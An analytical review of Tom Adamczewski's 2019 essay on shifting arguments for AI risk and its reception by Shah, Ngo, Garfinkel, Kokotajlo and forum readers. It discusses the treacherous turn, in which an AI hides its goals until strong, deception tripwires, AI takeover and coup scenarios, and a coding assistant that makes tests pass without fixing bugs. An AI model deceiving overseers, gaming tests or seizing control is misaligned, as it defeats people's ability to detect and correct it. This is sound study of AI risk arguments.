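# Tom Adamczewski's "A shift in arguments for AI risk": how it was received and whether its diagnosis held up

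## What the essay claimed

Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) discusses the reasons people give for worrying about advanced artificial intelligence. Much of that worry is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. By 2019 a growing community of researchers and donors thought that making advanced AI go well deserved priority over most other causes. Adamczewski argued that its members held this view for several quite different reasons, that the reasons people gave had recently been changing, and that the newer ones had less detailed work behind them than the older ones.

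The classic arguments for AI risk are those made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, above all in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave one reason why a shift away from them would matter in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), which came out a month before Adamczewski finished drafting. If a field's conclusions stay the same while the reasons for them change, Ngo wrote, that is a warning sign of motivated cognition, in which people find reasons for what they already want to believe. Ngo thought this was only weak evidence, and offered a more charitable reading, which he credits to Beth Barnes, that a complicated subject may simply attract many lines of thought. For example, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a thoughtful person could have given at least four separate reasons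 to fear one.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

According to Adamczewski, the argument of *Superintelligence* has three features. It attributes the danger to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want. It assumes a discontinuity, a sudden large jump in AI capabilities rather than progress through many intermediate systems. It concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely.

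In the second feature, "sudden" can mean two things. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures a jump by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) By this measure, computer chess had a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress, but it didn't threaten anyone's control over the world. The jump in Bostrom's story has to be much bigger, because it must take a single system from something people can manage to something they can't.

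A "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, can be fast without including a jump in this sense. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* takes this distinction from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a continuous takeoff and describes AI as "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling is shorter than the last, so if one takes eight years, the next might take four, then two. The curve becomes extremely steep but stays continuous. A discontinuity would appear as a step, either in what AI can do or in how fast that is changing.

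### What the jump has to support

Adamczewski's central claim about the book is that its argument depends mostly on this second feature. He argues that without it, three intermediate steps toward catastrophe lose their support.

One is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor or AI system to take control of the world. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah set out the reasoning in his summary of the essay, *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time* (2019). To get such a lead, an AI system would have to be far more powerful than every other existing AI system. If progress is gradual, the most capable system has close rivals, and the people who want to stop it have systems that are nearly as powerful. AI Impacts similarly says that a decisive strategic advantage and a single deployment that decides everything both "arguably" require some large discontinuity. How much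 anyone should plan for those outcomes therefore depends on how likely a discontinuity is.

Engineers ordinarily make a technology safe through trial and error. Bostrom's argument depends on this failing, because otherwise people would notice misaligned systems and repair them. Adamczewski replies that in a continuous scenario AI stays at each level of capability long enough for people to gain experience with it, see small accidents and fix the cause. The slower the progress, the easier this is. He thinks a moderate discontinuity could bring accidents that kill thousands of people, but that it would take a very strong one to produce "a single moment in which the AI causes an existential catastrophe".

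The last step is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough to succeed. If this is possible, good behaviour in testing proves very little. But deception is a skill, and Shah's summary explains that if progress is gradual, the first systems with goals worth hiding would presumably be poor at hiding them. Some would reveal their aims, others would try to deceive people and fail, and their makers would learn from both. The first system to consider deception would be able to succeed at it only if AI development skipped this stage.

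Others have since put the same reasoning in more practical terms. In the toy example of *Continuity Assumptions*, developers train a large model while constantly monitoring its performance on a set of deception tasks that serve as tripwires. If capabilities grow continuously, no single training step takes the model from being very bad at deception to killing everyone, so the developers get more than one try. They might also bootstrap by aligning a system about as powerful as themselves, then setting up a process that preserves its alignment as they train its successors.

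These steps do not all need the same kind of jump, though. Trial and error and the treacherous turn concern what people can learn from one generation of AI before the next arrives. The decisive strategic advantage concerns how far the leader is ahead of everyone else at a given moment, and speed alone can widen that lead. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its systems are about 19 per cent better if capabilities double every two years, but sixty-four times better if they double every month, even without a discontinuity. So the case that Bostrom's argument needs a literal jump looks stronger for some steps than for others, and "discontinuity" needs a broad meaning to apply to all of them.

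If the essay is right that the argument in *Superintelligence* depends on a discontinuity, then someone who expects gradual AI progress needs a different argument for the book's conclusion. This would not rule out a discontinuity or mean that gradual progress is safe.

### Misalignment without a jump

Adamczewski credits the main replacement argument to Christiano and to Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts. They keep the alignment problem as the source of danger but drop the assumption of a discontinuity. They argue that if people deploy AI systems more and more widely through the economy without solving the alignment problem, the systems will pursue aims that differ somewhat from ours. As these systems do more of what shapes the world, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future, even if no single system seizes power.

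Shah notes that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most intelligent agent and the next most intelligent ones. The gradual story depends instead on the gap between AIs and humans. A thousand equally capable AI systems, none able to dominate the others, might still together leave people with little say.

The gradual argument predates 2019. Christiano (2014) sketched it in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* in August 2014, the same summer Bostrom's book appeared. He expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth, probably by a factor of ten or more, and to push human wages down, probably to very low levels. He also predicted that human values would not be the only values shaping the future. The "shift" in Adamczewski's title is thus a change in which arguments were prominent, not the invention of a new argument after the older one ran into trouble.

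Grace and Christiano had also looked directly at whether a discontinuity was likely. In a February 2018 post for AI Impacts, Grace considered whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. Both surveyed the arguments for expecting a discontinuity and judged them weak, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. The DeepMind researchers broadly agree. The argument they find most compelling is that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many new abilities at once. Their example is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This technique begins to help only in models above a certain size, but results with it improve smoothly as models grow. The apparent threshold is the size at which those results overtake the results without it, which also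 improve smoothly.

Adamczewski still saw a gap in the gradual argument, because it was unclear why people wouldn't fix misalignment early, while AI systems were passing through intermediate levels and were too weak to do much harm. Bostrom's successors drop the discontinuity, which makes their premises easier to believe but also restores the chances to learn by trial and error that a discontinuity would remove. They therefore have to explain why people would waste those chances. Adamczewski also found Christiano and Grace agnostic about whether the harms they describe are bad enough to be called an "existential risk".

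### Risks that do not come from misalignment

Another group of arguments also doesn't depend on the alignment problem. The AI may do exactly what its owner wants, and the harm comes from the owner or from competition between owners. Adamczewski discusses three of these arguments. The first is that people might misuse AI, either malicious individuals or governments that use it to make a totalitarian regime hard to overthrow. The second is that AI might make war between great powers more likely. The third is that competition might cause value erosion, a term Adamczewski takes from Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance. Dafoe worries that competition will favour the countries, companies or autonomous AIs that are best at competing, whatever their values. If those with bad values win, the bad values may become permanent.

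None of these arguments depends crucially on a discontinuity, which is an advantage for anyone who doubts that one is coming. Adamczewski had two complaints about them. First, nobody had worked them out in as much detail as Bostrom gave to misalignment, and the case for them was scattered across a few blog posts. In particular, it was unclear why they were arguments about AI, since any important technology can help malicious people or upset the balance between states. Second, he judged that these risks are rarely existential, because a war or a dictatorship can be terrible without permanently ending humanity's prospects.

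The second complaint matters only to people whose main concern is the long-term future. Someone who wants to prevent great harm this century has reason enough to worry about a war between nuclear powers, even if humanity would recover. But many of those who prioritised AI did so because they thought the interests of all future generations outweigh those of people alive now. For them, a disaster from which humanity recovers matters far less than one from which it doesn't, so an argument that establishes only a risk of recoverable disaster gives them a weaker reason to prioritise AI than *Superintelligence* did.

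### Three attitudes and a request

Adamczewski described three attitudes these long-termists might take to a discontinuity. Some might prioritise AI because of arguments that rely on a discontinuity, and think one probable. Its likelihood is a crux for them, because changing their minds about it would change their decision. Others might prioritise AI for reasons that have nothing to do with a discontinuity. A third group might focus on the possibility of a discontinuity without caring much how likely it is, because they see no other plausible way of affecting the long-term future.

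The three people should respond differently to strong evidence that AI progress will be smooth. The first should look for a different cause to work on, while the second should carry on as before. The third would also carry on, at least as long as some chance of a discontinuity remained, because they think there is nothing better to do. From the outside, though, all three look alike, because they work on the same problems and say that AI is a priority. Adamczewski called the attitudes stylised and expected many people to hold some mixture of them.

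Adamczewski therefore asked people who prioritise AI to say which argument actually moves them. He expected their answers to help in judging how strong the case for prioritising AI is and so, as Shah adds, how much money it should get. The answers would also affect the choice of work within the field, since somebody worried about a treacherous turn and somebody worried about great-power war have little reason to fund the same projects. Finally, they would prevent misunderstandings with sceptics and sympathetic outsiders. For example, a critic might waste time arguing that AI will not leap to superintelligence overnight to a listener who never thought it would.

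### A draft from February

Adamczewski wrote the essay in February 2019 at the Governance of AI Programme, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. He posted it on his blog, *Fragile credences*, on 25 May, under the name Tom Sittler. He was about to start a new job and did not expect to have time to revise, so he published the February text "despite significant flaws". Ngo posted a link and an extended summary on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, and Shah summarised the essay in July.

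In March 2019, after the draft was finished but before it appeared, Christiano published a fuller account of how AI might go wrong gradually, which Shah refers readers to under the title *More realistic tales of doom*. Because of the delay, the essay's complaint that the gradual argument lacked detail was already a little out of date when most people first read it.

In the acknowledgements, Adamczewski thanks twelve people for help with earlier versions. They include Ngo and Shah, so two of the people who did most to publicise the essay had seen it before it came out. He singles out a thirteenth, Ben Garfinkel, writing that "many of the ideas in this document were originally his". Garfinkel later questioned the classic arguments under his own name, notably in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Where he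 and Adamczewski agree, they are therefore not independent sources of the same doubt.

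## How readers responded

The most prominent response came from Rohin Shah, who made the essay the lead item in issue 59 of the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research. He had first posted a draft of his comments under the essay on LessWrong. He was glad to see work of this kind because the risks people care about strongly influence what research they should do. But he wasn't satisfied with the suggestion that gradual progress would let people fix misaligned AI systems while the systems were still weak.

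### "Aligned enough"

Shah had two reasons. People who notice that a system is misaligned may not find it easy to repair, and they may want to keep using it anyway, because a weak system can be "aligned enough" to be useful. In either case they might leave the error uncorrected, and then trial and error would not make the technology safe. Suppose a company's AI programming assistant sometimes makes a test pass without fixing the bug behind it. If the assistant still saves each programmer several hours a week, the company will probably keep it and look for a remedy later. The same fault could do far more damage in a more capable successor, and by then the company would find it harder to do without the system.

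Competition between AI developers doesn't remove this problem. Shah distinguishes the gap between the leading AI and the next from the gap between AIs and humans, and one can shrink while the other grows. If the leading laboratory shared everything it knew, its rivals' AIs would catch up with its own, but they would also move further ahead of humans. If several companies are close to the frontier, a takeover by one system is therefore less likely, but we can infer little from this about whether people will stay in control.

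Shah still expected people to cope with misalignment if it arose. He attributed this mostly to "meta-level faith in humanity", since nobody had a good account of why the problem wouldn't occur or how people would solve it. He wanted such an account before he could be confident that AI would be beneficial. He said only that misuse, war and value erosion could be risks and that he had no idea how likely they were.

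Shah himself was moved by a more general argument, that AI will have a very large impact and so it is worth some effort to make that impact good. This argument doesn't depend on a discontinuity or on any particular kind of failure. Ngo had included much the same argument in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, with Ben Garfinkel's caveat that a large impact is a reason to act only if people can influence it. Perhaps nobody living through the start of the Industrial Revolution could have steered its long-term effects. Ngo guessed that AI would be easier to steer because the transition would be quicker and power would be more concentrated during it. His guess relies on some of the assumptions about speed that the general argument was supposed to avoid.

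### The comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum

One LessWrong reader agreed that slower progress makes alignment easier, but asked how slow it would need to be. The reader was fairly confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be safe, and less sure about faster ones. In the reader's scenario, AI accidents get worse for years or even decades, either because alignment is very hard or because safe systems are much less powerful and people can't resist tinkering with the unsafe ones. Each accident causes a bitter political dispute. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help with alignment. The accidents continue until one of them is an existential catastrophe.

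The reader offered this as "just a thought", but identified a real weakness in the case for learning by trial and error. To learn from small accidents, engineers need time to find the fault and governments need time to agree on a response, and the governments could easily take longer.

Another reader suggested that the field's membership had changed more than its arguments. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger from AI was bad people using it, but others did not count them as part of the field. By 2019 the field included more of them. If so, the mix of arguments could change without anybody changing their mind.

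The reader also doubted that all the older concerns depend on sudden growth and that none of the newer ones do. One early worry was whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its values, which doesn't depend on sudden growth. Arms races are a newer worry, but countries race because they expect a sudden gain in capability to reward whoever gets there first. An argument can therefore depend on people expecting a discontinuity, even if none comes.

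A third reader welcomed more discussion of how values might erode, but feared that alignment work could contribute to that erosion. If developers formally encode human values and enforce them, they might reduce the diversity of values that the reader wanted to preserve.

One reader guessed that the essay had circulated privately before it was published. This discouraged the reader from commenting, since others might already have made the same points and Adamczewski, busy with a new job, might not reply. The reader thought that some of the essay's open questions had fairly obvious answers, and wondered whether nobody had suggested them or whether Adamczewski had found them inadequate. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a link to the essay drew almost no response. One commenter there proposed that the site automatically link such posts to their LessWrong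 counterparts, but added that there hadn't been much discussion of this one.

An objection can be good even if only one person raises it, but a few comments can't show how common a view is in the field. The commenters were self-selected, some of the best-informed readers had already given their opinions in private, and people who agreed had little reason to comment. For the same reasons, the short threads are poor evidence that the essay had little influence.

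### How a 10 per cent chance can decide

The most precise objection on LessWrong came from a reader who pointed out that Adamczewski's three attitudes leave out people who think a discontinuity is improbable but likely enough to be worth preparing for. The attitudes cover people who think a discontinuity is probable and people who would focus on one however unlikely it was. People in the middle position would change their priorities if they came to think a discontinuity was even less likely.

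To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone is choosing between a career in AI safety and one in preventing pandemics. The AI career will reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 if a discontinuity comes, and will achieve nothing if none does. The pandemic career will reduce the chance by 1 in 200,000 either way. If a discontinuity has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the AI career has an expected benefit of 1 in 100,000, twice that of the pandemic career. At 5 per cent, the two are equal. At 2 per cent, the AI career's expected benefit is only 1 in 500,000, so the pandemic career is the better choice.

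This person thinks a discontinuity has only a 10 per cent chance of happening, yet its likelihood is still a crux. Lowering the estimate from 60 to 10 per cent would not change their choice, but lowering it further to 2 per cent would reverse it. So a critic has to show that a discontinuity is less likely than some threshold, not just that it is unlikely. The threshold depends on what else the person could be doing. Someone who sees no other way to affect the long-term future has no worthwhile alternative, so their threshold is close to zero.

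The reader allowed that Adamczewski may have used "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The reader had the impression that many people motivated by a discontinuity held this middle position, but didn't claim to know how many. The reader also connected the omission to outsiders' common misunderstanding that people who work on existential risks think catastrophe is likely. The reader believed that most people in the field think it is unlikely but extremely important.

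### Whether changed reasons count against a conclusion

Ngo wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* after a conference on beneficial AI at which the attendees' reasons for concern struck him as very varied. He set out six arguments, and thought that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others:

1. A superintelligent AI will pursue some goal as hard as it can. Nobody can write down a goal that captures human values, and the AI will improve too quickly for people to correct it.
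2. Even if people knew exactly what goal they wanted an AI to have, they don't know how to make one that actually tries to achieve it.
3. AI systems that need no breakthrough in our understanding of intelligence could come to dominate the economy, and competition will punish anyone who slows down to align them.
4. No human is safe with absolute power over the long term, so an AI that faithfully carries out even a very altruistic person's values might still produce a bad future.
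5. People could use obedient AI to invent weapons, entrench dictatorships or attack infrastructure.
6. AI will have a very large impact, and may leave humans as only the second most intelligent species on the planet.

Only the first argument on the list depends on AI improving too fast for people to step in. In January 2019, the variety of the arguments bothered Ngo, because people may change their reasons to protect a conclusion they already hold. He later came to see most of them as parts of a single argument.

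Wei Dai, who had taken part in these debates since their early days, thought this was unfair to the field's founders. He replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had been made early on, but less clearly and with less emphasis. For example, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, already reflected the worry that people's present values might be unsafe. Early writers also favoured a single power in control of the world, partly because they feared that competition among many powers would end badly, which is close to Ngo's third argument.

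Ngo apologised and said he had meant the field as a whole. He gave three possible explanations for the changes he had seen: new people might have joined because of the old arguments and then rejected them, the original proponents might have changed their minds, or the arguments might have stayed the same while the emphasis changed. He counted the first two as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai objected that some of this happens in any field, including important ones. Ngo answered that he had found more change than he expected, and that this had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

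These positions are compatible. A change in arguments counts against a field only to the extent that such changes are more common in mistaken fields than in sound ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of mistaken fields and 60 per cent of sound ones would change their arguments this much in a decade. Someone who was 75 per cent confident that AI safety was a sound field should then become about 69 per cent confident. That is a small reduction, and someone who had already allowed for the changes shouldn't make it again.

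On the EA Forum, a reader of Ngo's post argued that a shift in arguments is worrying when people find that their original reason for a belief is weak and then switch to another. The reader did not find it suspicious to have several good reasons for the same conclusion, especially as a powerful agent might well be dangerous in several ways at once. Ngo agreed that the evidence was weak, but said that some changes didn't fit this description. For example, newer researchers tended to think an intelligence explosion less likely, although it was a key part of the first argument. This is close to the change Adamczewski described.

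Another participant in the discussion suggested that people stopped emphasising the intelligence explosion because the argument no longer needed it. Successes with specialised AI had made it more believable that people could build every component of a superintelligence themselves. If taking over the world requires 5 mental abilities instead of 500, we don't need to assume that an AI must first improve itself to acquire them. I find this the most helpful of the three explanations, but it is also incomplete.

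The speed of the intelligence explosion had also explained why nobody would correct the AI in time, so people who no longer assume such an explosion need another explanation.

### Does *Superintelligence* rely on a jump?

The same dispute came up later in a LessWrong thread called "The epistemology of AI risk", which linked to a blog post by Philip Trammell. Trammell describes a selection effect in which people who find the first arguments for a cause weak tend to stop reading, so those who know the arguments best are mostly believers. One reader replied that they knew the arguments and remained sceptical, and mentioned "a shift in arguments" among researchers. That is Adamczewski's phrase, but nobody in the exchange names him or his essay, so it is uncertain how far they were responding to him.

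Another reader asked whether researchers had abandoned any core argument of *Superintelligence*. The sceptic cited the idea that a single project could leap ahead of the world, and asked why researchers would need new arguments if the old ones were sound. The other reader replied that raising a problem Bostrom hadn't discussed doesn't make his arguments unsound. This reader didn't recall the book relying on a discontinuity, or even mentioning one, but was much less sure of the second point. The reader did believe that the book predicted extremely fast progress once AI could do anything humans can. Bostrom had also compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. The sceptic thought that in a gradual version, the children would get a series of increasingly powerful firecrackers.

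Bostrom's book does mention a discontinuity. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes his suggestion that if programmers lack one key insight for a long time, the AI they build once they find it "might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". The critic calls this grossly implausible because AI research had progressed slowly but steadily over the previous 60 years.

It is harder to say whether Bostrom's book relies on a discontinuity. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration: slow ones take decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. He models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. If the AI does most of this work itself, optimisation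 power might rise in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow exponentially if recalcitrance were constant, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance fell in inverse proportion to intelligence, with no jump in either case.

The reader's recollection was therefore right in that Bostrom's argument doesn't need a literal jump. But a takeoff that lasts a few days leaves people almost no time to learn from the intermediate systems, even if progress is smooth. Adamczewski's point still holds if "discontinuity" includes progress too fast for anyone to respond to.

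### A gradual takeoff with one winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) challenged a claim he had heard several times in conversation, that gradual progress prevents any one project from taking control. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

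Kokotajlo argued from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage; at 100 times faster, about four months should be enough. He thought an AI project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries while using everyone else's public ones, so it wouldn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up less than research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb.

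Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he thought none of his critics had noticed. A project with 90 discoveries that its rival lacks is three years ahead if the rival gains 30 a year. If research becomes ten times faster and most new discoveries are public, the rival gains 300 a year, and the same 90 discoveries amount to a lead of less than four months. A 30-year lead at the old pace and a three-year lead at the new one both require 900 secret discoveries, so faster progress alone brings the leader no closer to dominance.

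The result is different if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows even though the second car stays three seconds behind. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the world's progress the leader makes in private. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also reported that Christiano thought a major country, but not a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company might instead gain control of its government, for example by using advanced technology to lobby it.

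The correction mostly supports Adamczewski. A decisive strategic advantage remains possible without a discontinuity, but it is harder to gain the more widely developers share progress. By the time of the review, Kokotajlo was more worried about a coup in which many powerful AI systems join together against human control. The AIs together would have to be far ahead of people, but no single AI would have to be far ahead of the others.

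## Two other re-examinations of the argument, by Garfinkel and Ngo

Ben Garfinkel publicly questioned the case for AI risk before Adamczewski wrote his essay, in a talk at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018. A transcript came out in February 2019. The talk starts from the general argument that later moved Shah, that AI will have a very large impact and so must be worth trying to influence.

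In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel accepted that AI would have a large impact but denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that people who want to improve the distant future need leverage, which means finding something that could still go either way but will last once it is settled. He doubted, for example, that an Englishman in 1780 had much leverage over the Industrial Revolution.

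In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question session from July 2020, Garfinkel explained this with the example of farming. Early human communities that adopted farming gained an advantage over their competitors, who had to adopt it too or lose influence. Farming therefore spread even though people often seem to have preferred hunting and gathering, and no group could have chosen a different outcome. He thought AI might be different if one community became much more powerful than all the others, or if values became more stable once machines ran most things. One community is more likely to become that powerful if progress is sudden and concentrated in one place, so the case for leverage also relies partly on a discontinuity.

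Two readers of the talk thought AI offered more leverage than the Industrial Revolution did. One pointed out that an AI accident might kill everyone and that safety research could make this less likely, though this reply works only if the danger of such an accident is real. The other noted that a triangular wheel would not have worked, whereas many different kinds of AI might become powerful, so early choices could matter.

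### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel considered three ways AI might do lasting harm. One was instability. AI might change which countries are powerful, make attack easier than defence, or lead governments to misjudge one another, and any of these could cause a war. He found many of these concerns plausible and badly under-researched. But nobody knew how worried to be, and a mid-sized war might have little effect on the distant future.

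Another was lock-in, where a decision about AI fixes some feature of the world for a very long time. The US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have shaped events for generations, and the major religions have done so for thousands of years. He thought such cases were rare, and that people could seldom have predicted which choices would turn out well. He didn't expect irreversible decisions about AI any time soon.

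He spent the most time on accidents. In the standard story, a single AI system makes a massive jump in capabilities, researchers then give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal so effectively that nobody can stop it. For example, the owner of a paperclip factory tells a superintelligent AI to maximise production, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips.

Garfinkel doubted the jump and thought the story had the order of events backwards. In machine learning, developers choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable while they train it. He also did not see why human preferences should be too subtle for a machine to learn. Developers had trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing either.

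One reader replied that the paperclip story was never meant to predict how people would build AI. In the original texts, the jump comes from an AI that improves itself, so the AI already has goals when it happens. The reader added that any AI with non-human values would be dangerous, whether or not it had misunderstood an instruction. Another reader asked why, in that case, the complexity of human values had been part of the argument, and said this sounded like "justification drift".

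Garfinkel himself used that phrase for the pattern that also worried Ngo, in which people keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change. Asked whether he had seen it, he gave himself as an example, since he had once worried mainly about accidents and now gave more weight to instability. He also knew technical researchers who no longer relied on a single massive jump but still worried about accidents. This is close to Adamczewski's diagnosis, which drew on Garfinkel's ideas.

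### The "brain in a box"

Garfinkel gave the fuller critique in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He first recorded it about nine months before its release in July 2020, and later re-recorded parts that he and his interviewer weren't happy with. Lempel and colleagues devote a section to the "brain in a box", Garfinkel's name for a scenario in which one AI system with broad, humanlike intelligence suddenly appears in a world that has seen nothing much like it. He thought it more likely that specialised systems would slowly become more general. In that case, there might be no clear day on which AGI arrived, and specialised systems might even remain more useful than general ones.

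Garfinkel argued that if progress is smooth, no single training run decides everything. Developers will train countless systems of middling ability over several years, for many different purposes. He thought an accidental extinction would then require two unlikely things: a training method that looked promising would have to produce murderous systems, and its serious flaws would have to go unnoticed until such a system existed. Like Adamczewski, he expected early attempts at deception to fail and reveal the problem.

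A questioner asked whether the first AGI might still pull ahead if it took control of many specialised AI systems and its nearest rival was months behind. He replied that people would probably hand over control of such systems gradually too, but he was unsure how uneven progress would need to be for one group to get far ahead.

He wrote that if most AI systems were badly misaligned, humans could no more rely on rivalry between them for protection than endangered gorillas can rely on wars between human communities. He thought the main benefit of smooth progress was the chance to learn from small accidents, not the spread of power among many systems.

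### From possible goals to actual ones

The classic arguments also rely heavily on two other ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to seek power, since power helps with nearly everything. Garfinkel accepts both as usually stated, but he objects that people had treated them as almost enough to establish a high level of risk.

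The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. We might connect the two by assuming that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate jobs, so that the first could be finished before anybody had managed the second. Garfinkel rejects this assumption. If someone trains a house-cleaning robot only to minimise dust, they will see their mistake long before it learns to take over the world, and probably before it learns to use a door handle. He allows that capabilities and goals can be separated to some degree. For example, changing a minus sign in the code of the chess computer Deep Blue would probably produce a program that is fairly good at losing.

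He makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. Even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, developers don't pick goals at random. Most possible mixtures of chemicals would make bad medicine, but we can infer little from this about what pharmacists sell. The comparison assumes that developers, like pharmacists, can test their product properly before they release it.

One questioner doubted that they could, citing the algorithm that chooses what each Facebook user sees. If the company trained it to keep people on the site and made it vastly more powerful, it might learn harmful methods and hide them from the engineers. Garfinkel thought it might cause addiction or polarisation, but wouldn't develop long-term aims, because a browsing session is short. To learn to manipulate the outside world, it would also have to try many strange strategies that scored badly, and he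 expected people to notice. The questioner answered that Facebook wants users to stay for years, so it has a reason to train for long-term results. The engineers would be warned only if the system did something alarming before it was clever enough to know that it shouldn't, and the questioner didn't think anyone could be confident either way.

Another questioner suggested that if goals and capabilities develop together during training, as Garfinkel argued, developers might know exactly which goals they want and still be unable to produce them, because the only methods that make a system capable also give it the wrong goals. Garfinkel replied that people would then have no reason to build the system, since nobody sane knowingly destroys themselves. He thought two exceptions were possible but unlikely. A state might build such an AI as a deterrent, like a nuclear weapon, or a group that wanted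 to end the world might build one.

His reply is most convincing when the people who build a dangerous system know they will suffer for it. A third questioner pointed out that this often isn't so. Companies that make recommendation systems, advertising software or trading programs may profit from behaviour that harms their users or other investors, so they have little reason to correct it. Such harms are far less severe than extinction, but they weaken the idea that developers will solve alignment problems simply because their products won't work otherwise.

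### What Garfinkel kept

Garfinkel put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. He believed this was lower than most long-termist researchers in the field would say, but still "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern". According to one questioner, he had said in the interview that his estimate had fallen by an order of magnitude, which would put his earlier figure at roughly 1 to 10 per cent.

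He still considered AI safety and AI governance high priorities. In the 2018 talk he had guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on either with the very long term in mind, and he knew of no other cause with a decisive argument for it. He thought that the more gradual progress is, the more instability and bad lock-in matter compared with accidents. But accidents might be easier to prevent, because enough research could solve a technical problem, while avoiding some of the other risks might require stronger international institutions than any that has ever existed. He thought it plausible that researchers would do the most good by preparing for a brain in a box, although the idea made him uncomfortable.

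He also thought the classic arguments contained a sound intuition. If we create AI systems more powerful than we are, and their goals differ from ours, we won't be able to stop them from doing things we don't want, and the differences may be hard to detect while we are developing the systems. He didn't know whether anyone could turn this into a rigorous argument.

One reader thought Garfinkel had conceded more here than he realised. The reader argued that the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the prediction of eventual fast progress were correct, and that any argument for AI risk needs them. In the reader's view, early writers had a vague picture of the danger, and their only mistake was to take that picture for the whole argument. Later writers filled in the details, as happens in a new science. The reader concluded that the newer arguments should make us more confident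 in the older ones.

Garfinkel agreed about the first two ideas, which he considered insufficient rather than false, but not about speed. When Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, both assumed that growth would eventually become much faster, but they disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. If Hanson was right, the classic arguments contain a false premise, which adding detail can't fix. The reader's account therefore fits the parts of the argument about goals much better than the part about speed, which Adamczewski thought most important.

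### Had anyone changed their mind?

There was also disagreement in the question session about whether the shift had happened. Garfinkel remembered that a few years earlier, long-termists in the effective altruism movement had expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly. Some asked whether it was worth starting a doctorate in machine learning, since AGI might come before they finished. He was confident that average views had changed over the previous three years, but not sure why. He thought Christiano's influential 2018 case against a sudden takeoff could have been written in the mid-2000s, and machine learning had largely overtaken older approaches to AI by the time *Superintelligence* appeared. So new evidence couldn't be the whole explanation.

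Another participant remembered it differently, saying that the main positions were recognisable by 2016 and that by the summer of 2017 people at leading organisations were already saying something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". In this account, few people had changed their minds in major ways, but younger researchers had joined, many of them trained in machine learning, and they tended to agree with Christiano. Rohin Shah said his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He added that several of the newcomers, including him, had moved to machine learning from other fields because they thought it was a more promising route to safety. At least in their cases, the change came from their judgement of the arguments rather than from their training.

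All of this comes from memory, and Garfinkel warned that his own account might be exaggerated. He thought that by 2020 the classic arguments had little influence on most safety research but still shaped how people outside the core of the field chose careers and causes. Wei Dai objected to any suggestion that nobody had noticed the arguments' flaws before, and Garfinkel agreed that Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier.

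### Ngo's four premises

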